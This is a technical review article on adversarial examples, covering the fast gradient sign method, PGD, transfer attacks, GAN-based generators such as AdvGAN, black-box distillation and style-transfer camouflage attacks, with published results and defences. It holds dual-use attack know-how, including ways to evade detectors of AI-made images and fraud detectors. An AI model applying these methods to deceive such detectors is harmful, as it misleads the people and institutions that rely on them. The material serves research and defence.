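# Using GANs and transformers to generate adversarial examples for audio, images and fraud detection

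## Adversarial examples and the models that generate them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer, even though it still counts as a normal input of its kind. In the textbook case, someone changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) puts it in the wrong category. Speech recordings, insurance claims and card transactions can also be adversarial. The perturbation is the change added to an existing input, and the target model is the classifier or detector the attacker wants to mislead. Early attacks computed each perturbation by a separate search. Researchers have since trained generative models, which are neural networks that produce images, speech or data, to generate many adversarial examples.

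The problem is older than modern neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, points to work from 2004 on evading simple spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the name. They took an image $x$, picked a false label $l$, and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ give that label:

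$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between black and white. The search succeeded for every network and image tested. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but half of them were still classified correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

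### Goals, access and transfer

A targeted attack tries to make the model output a wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, so it needs $f(x')=t$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it needs only $f(x')\neq y$, where $y$ is the true label. The two goals are the same for a fraud detector with two possible outputs, but for an image classifier with a thousand categories, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one. This difference matters when comparing attack success rates, which measure the share of adversarial examples that the target model gets wrong in the intended way.

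Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the target model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Many real situations fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its trained parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but the main reason to study it, given by NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst case.

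A black-box attacker can train a surrogate model for the same task as the target, develop adversarial examples on it with full access, and then present them to the target. This works only if the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool a model other than the one they were made on. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between quite different types of classifier trained on handwritten digits. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made against logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The deep neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. The researchers also trained surrogates using only the labels returned by classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Those classifiers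 then misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting examples, respectively.

Those figures are from 2016, for small models and an easy task, and transfer was weaker in other experiments of the period. Szegedy and colleagues found rates of only 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other between two small networks. But their search stopped at the smallest perturbation that worked, and an example that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's. Papernot's team allowed larger changes. Adversarial examples still transfer between newer models. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studied detectors that decide whether a diffusion model made an image. The attacker in its tests knew the detection method but not which generator's images the target had been trained on. Examples developed on a surrogate trained on one generator's images misled detectors trained on other generators'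 images in almost every case.

### A small example and the fast gradient sign method

A classifier might multiply each of 100 features by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, add up the results, and label the input "legitimate" when the total is above zero. An attacker can change the label of an input that scores 0.3 by lowering every feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and raising every feature with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together the 100 changes lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.05.

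*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in general. With $n$ features, weights of average size $m$ and a change of $\epsilon$ per feature, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays at $\epsilon$. A photograph can have more than a hundred thousand pixel values, so tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the score.

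How small is small? Researchers limit perturbations with a norm, a measure of length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example above, quite different perturbations produce the same shift of 0.5:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | Features changed |
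|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 features by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 25 features by 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 25 |
| One feature by 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows every input value to change, but none by more than 0.05. This works well for photographs, where people don't notice a faint change to every pixel, but much less well for loan applications, where a clerk would find a hundred altered fields stranger than one.

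In a deep network no fixed weight tells the attacker which way to push a feature. The gradient of the loss takes its place. The loss $J$ is the quantity that training reduces, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the input shows, for each feature, whether a small increase would make the answer worse or better. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the direction and moves every feature by the full allowance:

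$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation and $\theta$ the model's parameters. For a two-class linear classifier, the formula gives exactly the attack in the worked example. For a deep network, it is an approximation that treats the model as linear near $x$ and requires only one gradient computation. This was enough to fool a 2014 network, which misclassified 89.4% of digit images altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A later refinement, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many such steps and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted distance.

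The fast-gradient method's success is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that deep networks fail because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked the premise directly and found that an image and its fast-gradient counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic that proves the effect for linear models is therefore only a rough approximation for deep networks.

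The same 2014 work proposed adversarial training, a defence that generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. It cut the error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that part of this apparent robustness came from gradients that had become uninformative, and that other attacks still succeeded. Training against stronger, multi-step attacks gave better protection. NIST still counts adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, although it requires a lot of computation and usually sacrifices some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

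### GANs, transformers and diffusion models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Both work on one objective, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator to lower:

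$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real data as real, and the second is high when it recognises generated data as generated. The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between the two networks. If they have unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generated data follow the same distribution as the real data and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every input.

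GAN training is not guaranteed to converge in practice. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks, the objective loses the mathematical shape that convergence proofs need. One known failure is collapse, where the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same output. In a fraud dataset, this would produce near-copies of a few cases.

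Nothing in the objective refers to a target model. A plain GAN produces realistic data, and an attacker has to add a further term that rewards errors by the target or by a surrogate. (Adversarial training, the defence, is also a different thing from the contest inside a GAN, despite the shared word.)

The transformer is a network design, whereas the GAN is a way of training, so a transformer can serve as a GAN's generator. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it for translation around an operation called attention. Each element of the input, say a word, a slice of sound or a field in a record, gets three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares an element's query with the keys of all the elements, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

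$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Any element can therefore draw on any other in one step, however far apart they stand. The original transformer wrote its output one element at a time, each new one depending on those before it. For invented records the attraction is plain, since the fields of a believable record have to fit together.

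A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality images. They mixed each training image $x_0$ with random noise $n$ to a degree set by the step number $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the image disappears. A network learned to predict the noise $n$ from the noisy image $x_t$, with squared error as its loss. Generation started from pure noise and took 1,000 steps, each of which subtracted a little of the predicted noise.

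Images from a diffusion model alone are no more adversarial than those from a plain GAN. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual ways to make them adversarial. Some attackers combine diffusion with an older method such as PGD. Others use the gradient of a surrogate classifier to steer the denoising steps towards images that the classifier gets wrong. By June 2026, a survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), covered such work on text and vision-language models as well as images.

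### Three jobs for a generator

A generator can take an existing input $x$ and output a perturbation $G(x)$, making the adversarial example $x+G(x)$. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) did this for images with a system called AdvGAN. Because the original input is available, a norm can measure how far the example is from it, and the original's label is the correct answer.

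A generator can also synthesise an input from scratch, such as a picture of a face or a recording of speech. There is then no original, so there is no distance from it to limit and no label to inherit. Someone has to label the input separately before the model's answer can be called wrong. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) excludes these inputs from its formal definition of an adversarial image because two of the definition's conditions refer to an original.

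A generator can also add invented records to a dataset. The detector need not misclassify these records, because their only purpose may be to change how it treats other records. NIST distinguishes this kind of attack from the others by timing. Inserting records into training data is poisoning, while altering the inputs to a trained model is evasion. Defenders also add synthetic fraud records to train or test a detector. They can use the same technique as attackers, with only the purpose and the labels differing.

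### What "realistic" means

An adversarial example has to pass as normal to whoever or whatever inspects it, which for an altered photograph is a person. A tight norm limit serves as a proxy for human perception, but many newer attacks drop the limit and recolour or redraw parts of the image, so only people can judge whether the result looks normal. Fazlija and colleagues require that the average human rating of how modified an image looks differ by no more than a set tolerance between altered and original images. Because the comparison is with the source images and not with an ideal photograph, a grainy altered image can pass if the originals are also grainy. They tested three recolouring attacks and three diffusion-based attacks with 346 participants, and all six failed. Many earlier papers relied on automated image metrics, which predict human perception poorly, so published claims that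 an attack is invisible are somewhat doubtful unless they were tested with people.

The standard for adversarial speech depends on how the attacker makes it. If the attacker alters a recording, the result should sound like the original. NIST cites an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that produces a waveform very similar to an existing one but makes a transcription model output any text the attacker chooses. If the attacker synthesises the speech from scratch, there is no original to match, so the voice only has to sound natural to a listener. It can be as loud, slow or emotional as natural voices are.

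A person may never read a financial record, but the record must still be valid under the rules of its domain. For example, a loan's instalment must match its amount, rate and term. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) list seven properties that an altered record should have. Four resemble the demands on images: a small total change, few altered fields, closeness to the overall distribution of the data, and little change to fields that normally vary little. The other three are specific to tables: certain fields must not change, values must stay within possible ranges (an age cannot go from 20 to 120), and fields that depend on each other must agree, so a new age needs the right age group. They tested five attacks against these properties and found a trade-off between effectiveness and imperceptibility.

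Methods borrowed from images do badly by this standard. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) applied the fast gradient sign method to a well-known table of census records, and the results visibly departed from the pattern of the data because a norm does not account for correlations or categorical fields. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found only one earlier line of attacks on tables that respected the relations between fields. It also cautions that a bank may have staff check doubtful cases by hand, and that a record that satisfies every rule can still look odd to them. An attack success rate for records therefore means little unless it excludes those that a simple validity check would reject.

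## AdvGAN: a network that perturbs images

AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, is an early use of a GAN to attack image classifiers. Each altered image goes to both a discriminator and the target model, and the generator learns from their outputs. In 2017, Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer had trained networks to produce adversarial images without a discriminator, and Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan had used a GAN to disguise malware. Most of the AdvGAN experiments used small images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories.

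### The three losses

The generator $G$ learns by lowering a weighted sum of three losses, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The adversarial loss measures how far the target model $f$ is from giving the altered image the wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x+G(x),\,t)$$

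Xiao and colleagues took the formula for $\ell_f$ from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. It compares the score of label $t$ with the highest score of any other label, and it falls to zero once $t$ has the highest score. The generator therefore can't lower $\ell_f$ further by making the target model more confident in an answer that is already wrong.

The GAN loss is the contest of an ordinary GAN, with altered images in place of invented ones:

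$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)$$

The real images given to the discriminator $D$ come from the original class, so a 3 that the target model classifies as an 8 still has to look like a 3.

The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The hinge loss penalizes only the part of a perturbation's length that exceeds the limit $c$. With $c = 2$, the penalty is 0 for a perturbation of length 1.5 and 0.6 for one of length 2.6.

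To find out what each part of AdvGAN contributes, Xiao and colleagues trained simpler versions on MNIST, capping the change to any pixel at 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The adversarial loss with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length gave an attack success rate of 86.2%. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge loss raised the rate to 91.1%, probably because a plain penalty rewards the generator for shrinking perturbations that are already small enough, even when that makes them less likely to mislead the target model.

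The full version, with the discriminator, reached 98.3%. This gain is harder to explain, because the discriminator trains the generator to make images look real, and that extra constraint would normally leave the generator less room to mislead the target model. The experiment doesn't show why the discriminator helped. It also gives only one figure per version on one dataset, and GAN training is unstable enough that chance could account for some of the difference.

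The researchers also altered 100 larger photographs of the kind found in ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories, and changed no pixel by more than 0.01. All 100 made Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, output the chosen wrong label. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and picked the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph 49.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The perturbations were clearly hard to notice, but the discriminator may not be the reason. People would probably miss such small changes from any attack, and the workers saw no images from the simpler versions.

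### One pass per image

For every image, an optimisation-based attack repeatedly runs the image through the target model, computes a gradient and changes the image slightly. AdvGAN does its optimisation once, while training a generator. The trained generator then perturbs each new image in a single pass, without computing a gradient or using the target model. When Xiao and colleagues timed the production of 1,000 adversarial examples, their optimisation-based attack took more than three hours, the fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds and AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds. These times exclude training the generator, so they overstate AdvGAN's speed advantage if the attacker wants only a few images.

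"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" calls this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target model's internals to train the generator but not to use it. Someone who had a copy of a classifier for a week could keep making adversarial examples after losing the copy, as long as the classifier stayed much the same.

The generator's loss also contains a fixed target label $t$, so an attacker who wants a different wrong label has to train another generator. TTP, a later generator-based attack, has the same restriction. A full test of it would have required 4,000 generators, one for each of 1,000 labels on each of four surrogate models. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls that computationally prohibitive and compares only ten labels.

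### Distilling a black-box model

An attacker who cannot access the target model's internals has no gradient with which to train the generator. Xiao and colleagues therefore used distillation: they trained a surrogate model to imitate the target's outputs, then used the surrogate's gradients to train the generator.

In static distillation, the attacker collects ordinary images, records the target model's output for each, and trains the surrogate $f$ to match the target $b$:

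$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{H}\big(f(x),\,b(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far two sets of predicted probabilities disagree. The attacker then trains the generator against $f$. The weakness is that $f$ has learned to agree with the target only on ordinary images. The generator looks for unusual images that $f$ gets wrong, and nothing has taught $f$ to behave like the target there.

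Dynamic distillation corrects the surrogate as the attack proceeds. In each round, the generator first trains against the current surrogate. The attacker then submits the generator's new images to the target model and trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs on both these and the ordinary images. If the generator has found a weakness that only the surrogate has, the next round removes it.

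The difference was large for most models:

| Target model | Dataset | Success with static distillation | Success with dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Static distillation had by far its best result on model C, which had the same architecture as the surrogate. This suggests that ordinary images can be enough to train a surrogate that already resembles the target, and that dynamic distillation matters most when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture.

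The attack relies on transfer, in the usual sense, from the surrogate to the target, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as independent of transfer. The attacker keeps adjusting the surrogate to make transfer more likely. This requires sending a steady stream of altered images to the target model. A defender can monitor or limit these queries, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, name vulnerability to query defences as a weakness of the method.

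### The 92.76% figure

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports first place in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". Many readers would take this to mean that the attack worked 92.76% of the time, as Zhu and colleagues do when they cite it as an attack success rate.

The challenge's page shows that 92.76% is the target classifier's accuracy under AdvGAN's attack, not the attack's success rate. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, trained a digit classifier to resist adversarial examples, published its architecture and training code, and kept its parameters secret. They invited anyone to submit altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The leaderboard ranks submissions by the classifier's accuracy on them, with the lowest first. The classifier got 7.24% of AdvGAN's submission wrong, or 724 images, and may have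 misread some of those without any attack. The runner-up, a PGD attack developed on three similar classifiers, left an accuracy of 93.54%, or 78 more images classified correctly than under AdvGAN's attack.

AdvGAN did somewhat better with white-box access during training. Xiao and colleagues report that it cut the accuracy of a published robust model from the same group to 88.93%, while PGD cut it only to 93.66%. But PGD gets stronger with more computation. On the leaderboard for the once-secret classifier, whose parameters the organisers released in October 2017, PGD with 50 random restarts cut accuracy to 89.62%. The best attack, from August 2021, cut it to 88.00%. The two sets of figures may come from different copies of the classifier, so the comparison is rough, but it shows little advantage for AdvGAN over a well-run PGD attack. The leaderboard also shows how well adversarial training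 can work on an easy task, since the classifier still classified 88% of the altered digits correctly after nearly four years of white-box attacks.

### Tests against defended models

Adversarial training stopped most of AdvGAN's attacks, although the AdvGAN paper also presents the method as strong against defences. Xiao and colleagues tested five classifiers, each with three kinds of adversarial training: on fast-gradient examples, on fast-gradient examples that partly came from other models, and on examples from a multi-step attack. AdvGAN had a higher success rate than both the fast gradient sign method and an optimisation-based attack in 14 of the 15 combinations, but its success rates ranged only from 5.6% to 29.5%. On the Wide ResNet, it succeeded 99.3% of the time without a defence and at most 20.8% with one.

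The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against an undefended model, then used its examples to attack a defended version. They acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model. An attacker who knew about the defence could train the generator directly against the defended model, and might succeed more often. The paper reports only one attack of this kind, the white-box attack on the challenge's classifier, which misclassified about 11% of the digits. Wiyatno and colleagues criticised the tests for a different reason. They objected that the defended models had trained only on fast-gradient examples, so the results might not hold for other defences, but this overlooks the multi-step training.

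### AdvGAN++ and GE-AdvGAN

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the generator the output of the target model's last convolutional layer and some random noise, instead of the image. That output summarizes the features the model uses to classify the image. The generator then produces the whole altered image, while a loss keeps it close to the original. The idea came from evidence that a classifier's internal features are easier to disturb than its input.

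Without defences there was little room for improvement, and success on the CIFAR-10 ResNet rose from 94.7% to 97.2%. The gains were larger on models with adversarial training. On the ResNet with fast-gradient training, for example, success rose from 16.0% to 29.4%. These comparisons are not quite fair, because the AdvGAN figures come from the original paper, which concentrated on targeted attacks, whereas AdvGAN++ is untargeted, which is easier. The table also swaps the labels of two defences in the AdvGAN column, although AdvGAN++ has the higher success rates either way. The new design gives up part of the semi-whitebox advantage, because the generator needs the target model's internal features for every new image, so the attacker has to keep a copy of most of the model.

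GE-AdvGAN left the generator's input alone and changed its training, to make the examples transfer better. In AdvGAN, the gradient that updates the generator has two factors. One describes how the loss changes with the altered image, and the other how the altered image changes with the generator's parameters. Zhu and colleagues replaced the first factor. They made $N$ variants $x_i$ of the altered image by adding noise and randomly strengthening or weakening its spatial frequencies, which correspond to coarse shapes and fine detail. They then averaged the gradients over the variants and kept only the sign:

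$$g = -\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L(x_i,y)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Different classifiers respond to different frequencies. A direction that raises the loss across many variants is less likely to depend on properties specific to one surrogate.

They tested the examples on seven ImageNet classifiers, including the one used in training. Depending on the surrogate, average success was 76.3% to 81.2%, compared with 24.5% to 44.7% for AdvGAN, and the perturbations were slightly smaller. The generator produced about 2,200 images a second, while the per-image attacks they tested produced 1.3 to 13.4. However, the AdvGAN baseline was unexpectedly weak. It misled Inception-v3 only 54.7% of the time even when trained on that model, whereas the original AdvGAN paper reported 100% success on 100 images with a much smaller perturbation. Some of the improvement may therefore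 come from a poorly trained baseline.

### How generators compare with per-image attacks

Supporters of generators argue that per-image attacks take a lot of computation and produce examples that transfer poorly to models with a different architecture (*NAT*, 2025). Tests from 2026 support the claim about computation but not the one about transfer.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared a large number of attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 images, one perturbation limit, and a ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. The 13 models they attacked were four convolutional networks, four vision transformers (transformers that treat an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. A few of the results:

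| Attack | Method | Average success on 13 models | Success on the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Per image, with varied inputs | 91.2% | 60.9% |
| MEF | Per image, with improved gradients | 77.5% | 47.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 41.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 52.2% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | Per image, one step | 30.3% | 40.0% |

GE-AdvGAN's success rate ranged from 68.1% to 90.3% on convolutional networks, but only from 12.1% to 37.8% on the vision transformers. LTP was the best generator. It is trained to make the altered image's internal features in the surrogate as different as possible from the original's, rather than to cause a wrong label, and this seems to carry over better to other models. It still came slightly behind the best gradient-based attack and far behind OPS, which averages over many random transformations of the image.

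The generators gained little against the adversarially trained model in the last column. GE-AdvGAN beat the one-step attack from 2014 by 1.2 percentage points. Most attacks in the benchmark scored close to 40% on this model, but the measure counts every wrong answer, so the model probably makes many of these errors on unaltered images too.

The benchmark also helps to explain the more favourable results in papers that introduce a new attack. Wang and colleagues found that several recent attacks, of more than one type, did not beat older ones under equal conditions. Their inventors had compared them with weak baselines.

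*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with two per-image attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, against four detectors of AI-made images. The network has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN, but like AdvGAN it is trained once and then alters each image in a single pass. The detectors caught 90.4% of synthetic images on average before the attacks. With white-box access, each of the three attacks brought this below 2%.

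The trained network needed 13 milliseconds per image, and the other two needed between 0.4 and 16 seconds. Whether the saving repays the cost of training depends on how many images the attacker wants. The break-even number is the training time divided by the time saved per image:

$$N_{\text{BE}} = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{per-image attack}} - t_{\text{trained network}}}$$

For the slowest detector, training the network took about 9,600 seconds. The trained network then took nearly 15.8 seconds less per image than MIG, so it made up the training time after 608 images. For the fastest detector, this took 7,956 images. Training a network therefore saves time for someone who wants to disguise tens of thousands of pictures, but a per-image attack is faster for a handful.

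The trained network's images transferred less well to detectors not used in its training, which caught 68.0% of them, compared with 45.8% of MIG's and 51.1% of MuMoDIG's. Its images were also less robust to JPEG compression. After compression, the detector used in training caught 32.2% of them again, but only 0.5% of MIG's.

### Training on generated examples

Adversarial training needs a constant supply of adversarial examples, which a generator produces with little computation. Xiao and colleagues therefore hoped that AdvGAN would also help defenders, but they didn't test this.

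Adversarial training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss $J$ low even under the worst permitted perturbation $r$ of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)$$

The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so an attack must approximate it. *DARD* (2025) describes the original version of adversarial training as mixing the loss on fast-gradient examples with the loss on ordinary images, usually in equal parts. PGD approximates the maximum better but requires several gradient computations for every image in every round of training.

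Training on attacks that take less compute can fail badly. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which the accuracy of a model trained on fast-gradient examples suddenly drops to nearly 0% under PGD attack. The model has learned to resist one predictable attack but not stronger ones. A model trained on the output of a fixed generator could fail in the same way. The obvious remedy is to keep training the generator along with the classifier, so that its attacks change as the classifier improves.

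In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network can approximate the best possible attack as closely as desired. They then trained a classifier and an attack network in alternation, much as a GAN trains its generator and discriminator, and compared this method with PGD training. They tested classification on four sets of two-dimensional points. Under attack, the classifier trained against the attack network made fewer errors than the PGD-trained one on two sets and slightly more on a third, while the results on the fourth depended on the attack. The two methods performed comparably on two small regression datasets, one on house prices and one on diabetes.

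This is encouraging as a test of the theory, but it is little evidence about images. An attack network for two-dimensional points has to learn a simple map of directions, while one for photographs has to find good perturbations in far more dimensions. Training on generated examples has matched PGD training on toy problems, but there is no good evidence yet that it gives image classifiers a better defence.

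Researchers also rarely use trained generators to test image defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that each work on one image at a time. The four are two versions of PGD; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works; and Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients.

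## Style transfer and whole-image generation

AdvGAN keeps its perturbations small, so an altered photograph looks almost the same as the original. Other attacks make visible changes disguised as something ordinary, such as rust on a road sign, or generate an entirely new picture. Defences built for small perturbations offer little protection against such images. But without a size limit, the attacker can no longer point to the smallness of the change as evidence that the picture still shows the same thing.

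### Content and style

Neural style transfer redraws one image in the style of another, such as a photograph in the brushwork of a painting. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) introduced the method, which uses a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. Each filter in the network responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears. In early layers the patterns are simple, such as edges and patches of colour, and in later layers they are closer to whole parts of objects.

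Let $F^l_{ik}(x)$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$ to an image $x$. The method treats the responses in the later layers as the image's content. It compares a new image $x$ with a photograph $p$ by adding up the squared differences. In the notation of *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016), with $N_l$ filters and $M_l$ positions in a layer, this gives

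$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_lM_l}\sum_{i,k}\big(F^l_{ik}(x)-F^l_{ik}(p)\big)^2$$

For style, the method throws away the positions and keeps only which patterns occur together. It multiplies the responses of two filters at each position and adds up the products over the whole image:

$$G^l_{ij}(x)=\sum_{k}F^l_{ik}(x)\,F^l_{jk}(x)$$

These sums, one for each pair of filters, form the Gram matrix. The style loss compares the Gram matrix of $x$ with that of the painting $a$:

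$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}(x)-G^l_{ij}(a)\big)^2$$

Suppose an image has only four positions, and one filter responds to stripes and another to orange. If the left half has orange stripes, both filters respond (1, 1, 0, 0), and multiplying their responses at each position and adding the products gives 2. If the orange stripes move to the right half, both respond (0, 0, 1, 1) and the sum is still 2, so the style is the same even though the content has changed. If the stripes are on the left and the orange is on the right, the sum falls to 0 because the image no longer has orange stripes.

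The algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the content and style losses are both low, while the network stays fixed. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* acknowledges that the separation of content and style is incomplete, so a strong enough change of style can also damage the content.

### AdvCam

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, added a term to style transfer that misleads a classifier. The attacker gives their system, AdvCam, a photograph, a region to alter and a style image, such as a stain or a patch of snow. AdvCam does not train a generator. It optimises the pixels of each image separately, by lowering a sum of four losses:

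$$\mathcal{L}=(\mathcal{L}_s+\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_m)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The style loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ makes the altered region resemble the style image, using Gram matrices from every convolutional layer. The content loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the later layers' responses close to those for the original photograph, and the attacker can leave it out if the region contains nothing recognisable. The smoothness loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which helps the pattern survive printing and photographing. The adversarial loss depends on the probabilities that the classifier gives to the true label $y$ and the chosen wrong label $\tilde y$:

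$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\log p(\tilde y\mid x')+\log p(y\mid x')$$

AdvCam's adversarial loss falls as the classifier gives the altered image $x'$ more probability for the wrong label and less for the true one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this loss counts relative to the disguise. After each step, AdvCam restores every pixel outside the chosen region.

No term limits how much a pixel can change, so a white pixel can turn dark brown if the style image is a brown stain.

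Printed attacks must also work when a camera views the object from a new angle, at a new distance or in different light. AdvCam therefore rotates, resizes and recolours the image during optimisation, and places it on random backgrounds. Its objective uses the worst result among these variations, instead of the average used by an earlier technique.

### The digital and printed tests

Duan's team developed the attacks on one copy of VGG-19, a convolutional classifier, and tested them on another copy trained separately. The attacker therefore knew the target's architecture but not its parameters. Attacks are usually harder to transfer to an unknown architecture.

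In the main digital test, Duan and colleagues took 150 photographs from five ImageNet categories and assigned a wrong label to each category, such as "entertainment center" for mailboxes. AdvCam succeeded on 122 of the photographs, or 81%. PGD, limited to a change of 16/255 per pixel, succeeded on 132, and an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed disc, succeeded on 101. In a separate test on 2,000 images, enlarging the altered region raised the success rate by up to 40%, and giving more weight to the adversarial loss raised it by up to 20%.

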